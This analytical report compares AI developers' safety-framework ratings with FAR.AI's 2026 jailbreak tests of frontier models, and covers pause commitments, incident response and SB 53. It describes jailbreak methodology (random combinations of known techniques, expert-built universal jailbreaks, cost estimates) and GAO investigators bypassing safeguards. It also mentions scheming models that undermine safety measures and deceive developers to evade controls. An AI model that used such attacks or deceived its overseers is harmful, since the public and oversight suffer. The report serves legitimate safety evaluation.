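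METR's quotations can also reveal strengths that SaferAI's scores don't reflect. xAI's conditions for release require a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The first condition looks like a numerical limit for a safeguard, although SaferAI gave xAI 0% for such limits. The second is lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

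Magic has an unusual commitment to halt development if its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, before it has prepared adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. It addresses a failure that comes before any safeguard breaks, because a developer without such tests doesn't know which safeguards it needs.

### Does anyone know who acts?

Criterion 4.1.4 requires a developer to describe in detail what it would do in an incident, including how it would limit the harm and whom it would tell. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising "regular safety drills" to make sure its emergency plans work. A drill can expose problems that are hard to see in a written plan, such as that the only engineer with permission to switch off the model is on leave.

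Anthropic also promised exercises for a model reaching a threshold that requires a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak. It got 50% because it said only that it "will develop" the procedures, gave few details of what staff would do, and did not mention telling outsiders. The first version of its policy had a more detailed escalation procedure and included planning for a pause. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework included safety drills, but OpenAI removed them from the current version, which scored 25%.

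xAI also scored 50%. It describes its response in more detail than most, but every step is optional. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately". Six months later, it had changed this to "may notify".

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. Microsoft's score seems too low. Its channels for reporting serious incidents and its promise to take remedial action "as appropriate" should count as a bare mention and earn 10%.

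Google DeepMind's 0% fits a wider lack of clarity about who is in charge. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that could review its decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that it remains unclear which body could halt a deployment without executives' approval. An employee who discovers a serious jailbreak outside working hours needs to know whom to call, and the framework gives no sign that there is a designated contact.

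It is clearer who makes the decisions at OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. FLI wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

One argument for leaving a single person in charge is that committees are slow, and each week of delay in the example allows about one successful attack. That speed is needed only to restrict a model, so a developer could let any of several senior staff do that immediately and require a committee's approval to restore it. SaferAI's checklist doesn't distinguish between these two decisions, so readers have to check the framework to see whether the developer does.

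### FLI's evidence on monitoring and incidents

FLI has no single indicator for contingency plans. Four of its indicators touch on the subject, and they belong to four different domains.

| FLI indicator | Domain | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks | Whether the developer commits to safeguards and keeps checking them |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Existential Safety | Whether it would notice and stop misbehaviour by models in internal use |
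| Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications | Information Sharing | Whether it would tell the authorities |
| Major Safety Incidents and Response | Current Harms | How it has handled harm that its systems caused or allegedly caused |

Unlike SaferAI's criteria, the last indicator can provide evidence of what happened after real failures. FLI notes that families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves. A developer's response to such cases is useful evidence of how quickly it fixes a safeguard and whether it admits the problem. It is weaker evidence of how the developer would respond to a large cyberattack, because different staff would probably handle that.

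The domain grades are too broad to show how a developer would handle a failed safeguard, so the reviewers' comments are more useful. On Existential Safety, they credit Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments as a constructive attempt, but judge the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also question its reliance on reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, because "detection is not prevention". In the jailbreak example, noticing the attack on the first day would not help unless someone then restricted the model.

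FLI finds no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. This is another reason to doubt the 50% that SaferAI gave xAI's commitment to stop. FLI also urges OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment in version 2.2, to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard safeguards.

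FLI also reports that Z.ai, which has no published framework, has "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", though the company's overall grade is still only D-.

FLI's survey also covers emergency response, and FLI publishes developers' answers in an appendix to the Index. An answer can be more informative than a framework if it describes something the developer has already done. The most useful details would be the date of the last drill, how long it took to withdraw the model and what went wrong. If a developer says only that it has a plan, the answer adds little because FLI cannot verify it.

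### What the law requires after an incident

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. These include catastrophic harm from a model, and death or injury resulting from stolen weights or loss of control. They also include cases where, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

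A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring may report an incident long after it happens without missing either one. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, so the new jailbreak in the example might not count until somebody used it to cause a catastrophe. A good contingency plan would start much earlier than the law requires.

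As METR's extracts show, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not oblige the developer to pause. Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice goes further by letting signatories proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. Signatories still define "acceptable" themselves, within the Code's rules.

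### How pause commitments changed in 2026

Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version required the company to pause training if it could not secure a sufficiently dangerous model, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, it argued that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. The second reason, which Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made in a post explaining the change, was that rigid commitments can distort how a developer assesses risk. If crossing a threshold automatically triggers a very expensive pause, the staff who interpret the test results are under pressure to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

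Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its decision at length, in contrast to xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. An explanation lets outsiders challenge the reasoning, but it does not replace the lost commitment.

FLI's reviewers were much more critical. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally, and that some had made a pause depend on their competitors. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

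Some of these changes predate 2026. OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, allows it to take competitors' safeguards into account. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. The retreat therefore began before Anthropic's announcement, although Anthropic gave up the most explicit promise.

Developers can also avoid a pause by changing their own requirements. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of corrupt or compromised insiders that its security for such a model had to withstand. SaferAI criticised the company for not justifying the change. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or avoiding a pause.

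By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most capable models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these statements are conditional on several well-resourced developers, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has committed to pausing first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

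The competition argument has some force for training. A developer that stops for a year could lose customers, researchers and influence over the rest of the industry, while its rivals build the same dangerous model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that fixed thresholds put cautious developers at a disadvantage. But no developer will pause if each waits for the others to do so first. Each developer that lowers its safeguards also lowers the standard by which the others judge their own.

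The argument is much weaker for a safeguard that fails after release. Taking a model offline for a week to repair a filter costs some revenue, but it does not give a careless rival the lead in AI. Successful attacks on a developer's model also remain harmful even if a competitor's filter is weak. A developer can therefore reject an unconditional pause in training and still promise, without conditions, to restrict a model whose safeguards have broken. The promise to restrict is worth checking for separately, because SaferAI's criterion combines it with the promise to pause.

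### How the ratings registered the retreat

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's old policy, so the company's 50% on criterion 2.2.4 is partly for a promise it has since withdrawn. OpenAI's 50% is more current because its framework has not changed.

Even a full rescoring of criterion 2.2.4 might be easy to miss in Anthropic's total. The criterion is worth 3.25% of the total, so a fall from 50% to 0% would lower the total by only 1.6 points. The actual fall could be smaller if version 3 still provides for withdrawing a released model.

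FLI's July 2026 edition takes the new policy into account, and its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change. Yet Anthropic's overall score fell only 0.01 points from the previous edition, and its B- for Safety Frameworks was still the best of the nine developers. Reviewers may have marked Anthropic down for the change and up for something else, such as its commitment to outside audits. The written findings describe the retreat, but readers can't tell how much it lowered Anthropic's score.

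## Compare the grades with ratings of practice and tests of safeguards

In the December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same score, 40%, for deployment safeguards. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried 1,500 jailbreaks on the three developers' models. It found 249 that worked reliably on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro in at least one area, such as explosives or cyberattacks. None worked reliably on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Equal scores for written safeguards can therefore hide a large difference in how well the safeguards work. Tests can reveal that difference but can't show what a developer would do after a failure.

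### AI Lab Watch up to September 2025

AI Lab Watch was an earlier attempt to rate what developers do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it alone, listed actions that would reduce extreme risks and used public information to judge how fully each developer had carried them out. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so his scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows his scores from July 2025.

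| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
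| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Three of these categories relate closely to whether a developer has prepared for failure. Planning covers the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that making models safe proves hard. Misuse prevention covers preparations to stop catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach through an API, which keeps the model on the developer's servers.

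Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. If developers can't reliably prevent this, Stein-Perlman wanted them to prepare to catch some scheming models and to find ways of using possible schemers safely. That amounts to a contingency plan, because it assumes that training has failed to produce a trustworthy model. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 8%.

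Planning, misuse prevention and scheming together account for 39% of the weight. Google DeepMind earned 3.7 of those 39 points, Anthropic 2.9 and OpenAI 1.0. Anthropic came first overall because risk assessment and safety research supplied about 21 of its 27 points. Its total therefore mostly reflects model testing and published research, and readers can learn very little from it about Anthropic's plans for failure.

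Stein-Perlman called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorsed his written assessments more than the numbers. In his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant, which is a fair question about any percentage based on one person's judgement.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which is still published, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. It measures how much they disclose, not how well they prepare for unknown risks or safeguard failure.

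### How FAR.AI tested the models

FAR.AI tests the products themselves. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

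The team then collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from published research, public code and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. One experienced red teamer put together another 500, choosing techniques that tend to work.

FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72.

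Testers ran the models under nearly the same conditions. They sent messages through each developer's API, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and gave the models no tools. They mostly set the models to reason at length before answering, which generally makes models harder to jailbreak. The Claude and GPT models that did best had a lower reasoning setting in the first round, so this difference did not favour them.

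Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. It counted an answer as a successful jailbreak only if the answer was usable, was relevant to the request and contained enough of the dangerous details that a full answer would include. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and agreed with the automated grades on 89%. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the answers that staff considered failed jailbreaks as successful, and it missed 23.6% of those that staff considered successful.

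Those misses probably make FAR.AI's totals too low, because a jailbreak has to appear to work on 75% of requests to count as universal. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on about 76% and just qualify, but one that worked on 90% would appear to work on about 69% and would not. The misses are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, however, because attacks on those companies' earlier models rarely produced any harmful answers in preliminary runs.

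### What the tests found

The table gives results for the newest model FAR.AI tested from each developer. xAI is now part of a combined company called SpaceXAI.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
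| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost is an average for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would face different costs, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a real attack. Grok 4.5 is cheap to break because about 1 in 16 random combinations worked, compared with 1 in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit and does not mean that anyone has broken either model for that amount.

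FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone at $24. It also overstates the result by suggesting that $58 is enough for an attack that works in every domain. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single domain, and most of the random ones worked in only one. Even the expert found no jailbreak that worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in biology, although 10 had worked on Grok 4.3.

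The zeros don't mean that no combination works. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work is probably below 0.3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for safety margins. But the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of them would be more than 300,000. The expert's 500 failed attempts make such a large number less plausible, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

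FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies. These cost more to run, but they can succeed against strong safeguards when fixed attacks do not. Determined people can also bypass safeguards in other ways. In November 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

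Another limit is that all of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a useless model that refused every question would get a perfect result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses this by rewarding models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques.

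### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that nobody can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks by using a known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues argue that any large developer can meet the standard, because several already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly.

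GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard offers one basis for comparison, but its requirements are low. In FAR.AI's tests, a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests about explosives does not count against a model. A developer could therefore meet the standard and still be far from the jailbreak success rate of below 1% that SaferAI gives as an example. Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it, because a model that fails is open to attacks that rival developers already know how to stop.

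Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. A developer can filter requests and answers, monitor the model's written reasoning, and look for warning signs in its internal activity. If a disguised request gets past the request filter, a check on the answer may still catch it. Timm and colleagues compare this approach to designing an aircraft to land safely after losing an engine. The grading rubric by Alaga and colleagues rewards this kind of redundancy.

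The Standard does not cover what happens when every layer fails. A developer could pass with no monitoring for new jailbreaks, no one on duty to restrict access and no plan to withdraw the model. Readers still need SaferAI's criteria and the frameworks themselves to assess these preparations.

### How the developers replied

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google DeepMind tests for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

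Shah's point about severity has some merit. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and usable, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker, so fluent instructions with a fatal mistake could have counted as a success. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's results provide evidence on how widely jailbreaks work and how easy they are to use, but almost none on how much capability they give an attacker.

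However, severity does not explain the gap between developers, because all the models faced the same requests and the Claude and GPT models refused far more of them. Google DeepMind would need to show that Gemini's answers were mostly wrong or harmless, but Shah's reply included no evidence of that.

### Why equal scores led to unequal results

The simplest of several innocent explanations for the contrast with SaferAI's 40% is timing, though a similar gap already existed in 2025. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, while FAR.AI tested models from 2026, and a developer's safeguards can improve or deteriorate in a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives results from early November 2025 on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5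 Pro scored 0.65. Anthropic (14%) and OpenAI (9%) also scored higher than Google DeepMind (4%) on misuse prevention in the last version of AI Lab Watch.

The age of the models doesn't explain the gap either. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before it tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same week as Gemini and found no universal jailbreaks for them.

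A better explanation is that SaferAI scored the developers' written frameworks, while FAR.AI tested their products. SaferAI gives 60% of the weight to how precisely a framework defines the safeguards and 40% to the evidence that they are good enough. The only plausible way to score 40% overall is to earn 50% on the first and 25% on the second. So none of the three developers had explained convincingly how it would prove that its filters would work. Because their frameworks had similar gaps, one developer could build strong filters and another weak ones under similar grades.

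Frameworks also tend to require the strongest safeguards only once a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer that believed its model was below the threshold could release it with weaker safeguards and still comply with its framework. If that happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the threshold or the capability tests would be as much at fault as the filters, though the model would be easier to misuse either way.

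Even a numerical limit may offer little protection, depending on how it is measured. xAI promises that its models will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but that limit would do little to stop attackers if the company measured it without jailbreaks. FAR.AI's expert found 385 jailbreaks that got Grok 4.5 to answer at least 15 in 20 harmful requests in at least one domain, though never in biology.

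FAR.AI also tested only one class of threat, people who try to misuse a model by sending it prompts. Its results don't cover theft of model weights or models that act against their developers' intentions. On security for model weights, Google DeepMind's framework sets clearer limits than the frameworks of its two rivals. FAR.AI's results therefore don't show that Google DeepMind is worse at safeguards in general.

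The pattern on misuse, though, extends beyond weapons and hacking to persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never agreed, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request without a jailbreak. This is only partly independent confirmation, because FAR.AI carried out that study as well.

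FAR.AI's earlier work may also have helped the two developers that did best, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then worked with both companies to reduce the risks. They may therefore have been better prepared for FAR.AI's methods than Google DeepMind or xAI, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair as a measure of general strength. This would not explain the gap on HarmBench, which Stanford measured. It also counts in favour of OpenAI and Anthropic that they acted when outsiders reported a safeguard failure to them.

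These explanations make the contrast less surprising but don't remove it. Tests from different years and organisations show the gap in resistance to misuse between Google DeepMind and the other two developers, but SaferAI's 40% score does not reflect it. Readers should check test results before assuming that two developers with the same score offer the same protection.

Even a rating that uses test results can fail to reflect the difference. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C for Current Harms. Its reviewers received their evidence before FAR.AI ran its tests, but the gap on HarmBench was already in the previous edition's material. The gap was easy to overlook because the sheet averaged HarmBench with four tests on which all three developers scored at least 0.96, so Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged 0.91.

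### Tests of newer models

Developers have released new models since July 2026, so FAR.AI's first results no longer describe their latest products. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of getting past those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

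Attackers can try more than once, so their overall chance of success is higher than these small figures. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 69% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that watches for suspicious accounts might block an attacker after the third try. Monitoring and a quick response are therefore important even for the model with the better score.

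Repeated tests could also provide evidence of how developers respond when safeguards fail. FAR.AI sent developers the full details of its successful jailbreaks before it published the report. If FAR.AI tried them again on the same version of Gemini or Grok a month later, readers would learn whether the developer had repaired its safeguards and roughly how long that took.

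## Work out why ratings disagree about a developer

In SaferAI's December 2025 paper, Google DeepMind scores 20% and NVIDIA 16%. If only the criteria on unknown risks, safety margins and safeguard failure counted, NVIDIA would lead by 19% to 17%. The order changes because the second comparison covers fewer criteria, while the rater, the frameworks and the individual scores stay the same. Many disagreements between raters have a similar cause. Others arise because raters use different versions of a framework, weight criteria differently, rely on reviewers' personal judgement or expect different standards.

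### A score for these three questions alone

Stelling and colleagues publish the weight of every criterion, so readers can calculate a total for the questions they care about. SaferAI has not published such a total. The choice of criteria and the sums below are original to this report.

A criterion's share of the overall total is its own weight multiplied by the weights of each level above it. Criterion 3.2.1.3, on improvements to a model after testing, makes up 15% of the score for monitoring key risk indicators (KRIs). That score makes up 40% of the monitoring score. The monitoring score is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share is therefore 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

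The table does this for eight criteria and works out Anthropic's result in full.

| Criterion | Share of SaferAI's total | Anthropic's score | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unknown risks before release (1.2) | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Findings update risk models (1.3.2.2) | 0.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Search after release (3.2.4) | 1.25% | 5% | 0.063 |
| Thresholds justified (2.2.3) | 3.25% | 10% | 0.325 |
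| Later gains (3.2.1.3) | 0.75% | 50% | 0.375 |
| Commitment to stop (2.2.4) | 3.25% | 50% | 1.625 |
| Notices a safeguard failure (3.2.2) | 5% | 42.5% | 2.125 |
| Knows who acts (4.1.4) | 1.563% | 50% | 0.781 |
| Sum | 20.663% | | 5.294 |

Anthropic earns 5.294 of the 20.663 points available on the eight criteria, or 25.6%. These criteria make up only about a fifth of SaferAI's total, so a developer can do well overall with very weak answers to all three questions.

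The next table repeats the calculation for the seven highest-scoring developers, with three variations. The first leaves out criterion 4.1.4, on who acts in an emergency. The second adds the criteria on elicitation (3.2.1.1) and retest frequency (3.2.1.2), which affect how large a safety margin a developer needs. The third gives the original eight criteria equal weight.

| Developer | SaferAI's total | Eight criteria | Without 4.1.4 | With elicitation and retests | Equal weights |
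|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 32.8% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Meta | 21% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 22.7% | 24.1% |
| G42 | 24% | 19.8% | 17.3% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| xAI | 16% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% | 14.4% |

The other five developers score between 5% (Cohere) and 12% (Amazon) on the eight criteria. Microsoft scores 18% overall but only 9% on these eight, because its best scores are all on other criteria, including security, retesting and how it describes its governance. A developer that matched the best score on each of the eight criteria would get 42%, compared with the peer ceiling of 54% for the whole framework.

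### How the choice of criteria changes the order

NVIDIA scores higher than Google DeepMind only because of one criterion, its promise of regular emergency drills. That promise supplies almost a third of NVIDIA's points, and without the criterion Google DeepMind would lead by 18% to 14%. Google DeepMind also gets nearly half of its points from one criterion, justifying its thresholds, for which SaferAI gave it 50% without finding a numerical safety margin. Without that criterion, Google DeepMind would fall to about 10%, below xAI's 14%.

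Small gaps between developers therefore mean little. If a developer's score for its commitment to stop rises one step, from 25% to 50%, its result on the eight criteria rises by 3.9 points. The gap between NVIDIA and Google DeepMind is about half that, and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is negligible.

In all four versions, Anthropic and OpenAI are in the top three, Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind, xAI is last of the seven, and no developer reaches a third of the available points.

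A narrower total also makes changes to important commitments easier to see. If Anthropic's newer policy scored zero for the commitment to stop, its result on the eight criteria would fall by almost 8 points to about 18%, below NVIDIA's, while its SaferAI total would fall by only 1.6 points. Even a score of 25% for that commitment would put Anthropic slightly behind Meta. These figures are only illustrative, because Meta's framework and other parts of Anthropic's policy have also changed.

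### Why FLI's grades do not allow this calculation

The same calculation would need a score and a weight for each indicator. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes neither, and each reviewer chooses their own weights, so the panel has no single set.

Very different indicator grades can produce the same domain grade. If a reviewer graded a developer A- on three of the four Safety Frameworks indicators and F on Risk Identification, the equally weighted average would be 2.78, a B-. Four grades of B- would produce the same letter. Anthropic's B- could therefore include either a failing grade or a decent one for finding unknown risks.

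Averaging the four domains that contain evidence on safeguard failure doesn't solve the problem, because they mostly measure other things.

FLI could fix this by asking reviewers to grade each indicator and publishing only the averages, which would keep individual reviewers' grades private. Readers could then choose their own weights, as they can with SaferAI's scores.

### How closely the rankings agree

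Three ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They come from SaferAI, FLI and AI Lab Watch (a scorecard of developers' practices that closed in 2025). The table gives each result, with the developer's rank among the five in brackets.

| Developer | SaferAI total, December 2025 | FLI Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch total, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | B- (1) | 27% (1) |
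| OpenAI | 33% (2) | C+ (2) | 17% (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | C- (4) | 5% (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | C (3) | 21% (2) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | D (5) | 3% (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the orders are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculating it for five developers means squaring the difference between each developer's two ranks, adding up the squares, multiplying the total by 6, dividing by 120 and subtracting the result from 1.

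The SaferAI and FLI rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Each moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. Between the SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rankings, Google DeepMind moves by two places, and OpenAI and Meta each move by one. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 0.7.

Five developers are too few for either figure to prove much. Of the 120 possible ways to rank them, 14 agree with SaferAI's order at least as well as AI Lab Watch's does, so a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about one time in nine. It would reach 0.9 or more about one time in 24.

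All three ratings put Anthropic first and xAI last, and most of their agreement comes from those two places. If we rank only the three developers in between, the correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is -0.5, so the ratings are a poor guide to the order of those three.

The 0.9 correlation between FLI's and SaferAI's rankings calls for further caution because FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. FLI's ranking also has a 0.9 correlation with AI Lab Watch's, although FLI took nothing from AI Lab Watch for its Safety Frameworks domain. One possible explanation is that reviewers' knowledge of a developer's wider safety work influenced how they judged its framework, but five developers are too few to test this.

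A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart in SaferAI's paper and 16 points apart in AI Lab Watch, but the correlation uses only which of them scored higher. To explain such a disagreement, readers have to look at what produced the scores.

### Five possible causes

Each cause suggests a different check.

| Possible cause | What to check |
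|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Whether the disagreement remains when both grades cover only published frameworks |
| Framework version | Whether both raters read the same version, and whether they already disagreed when they did |
| Weighting | Whether a modest change in the weights would reverse the order |
| Reviewers' discretion | Whether the written comments stress different strengths, and whether the panel has changed |
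| Standard | Whether the rater expects what other developers do, what the law requires or what aviation and nuclear power achieve |

Several causes can operate at once. Ruling some of them out is often easier than proving that one is responsible.

### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind in only one rating

SaferAI scores Meta higher than Google DeepMind (21% against 20%), but FLI grades Google DeepMind higher, both overall (2.01 against 1.32) and for Safety Frameworks (C against C-).

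Stelling and colleagues score only written commitments, and they attribute the disagreement to this difference in evidence. Meta gives more detail on how it models risks and how it monitors models after release, while Google DeepMind more often uses words such as "may" that leave it a choice.

The difference in evidence explains most of the 16-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in AI Lab Watch. After weighting, Google DeepMind leads by 7.6 points on risk assessment and 3.9 on safety research. These two categories make up about 70% of the gap, and neither measures how firmly a framework is worded.

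Evidence from outside the safety frameworks also explains much of the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in FLI's overall grades. Google DeepMind is only one grade step ahead of Meta for Safety Frameworks and for Governance and Accountability. It leads by two to four steps in the other four domains, which draw mostly on evidence from outside the frameworks. In Current Harms, for example, Google DeepMind has a C and Meta a D-.

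However, the kind of evidence can't fully explain the Safety Frameworks grades, because that domain also assesses published frameworks. The most likely cause here is weighting, combined with the reviewers' freedom to choose their own weights. FLI's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its security to RAND's levels. They recognised Meta's strong threat modelling but criticised its treatment of chemical and biological risks.

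SaferAI's scorers noticed similar strengths but weighted them very differently. Risk modelling is worth 10% of SaferAI's total, so Meta's lead (41% to 13%) gains it about 2.7 points over Google DeepMind. The criteria that reward using RAND's security levels are worth only 1.7%, so Google DeepMind's lead on them (63% to 38%) gains it just 0.4 points. A reviewer who gave security as much weight as risk modelling could easily reverse the two companies' order without disputing any of SaferAI's facts.

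A modest change in SaferAI's own weights would also reverse the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind scores seven points higher than Meta in risk treatment but lower in the other three dimensions. If risk treatment made up a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would come out just ahead.

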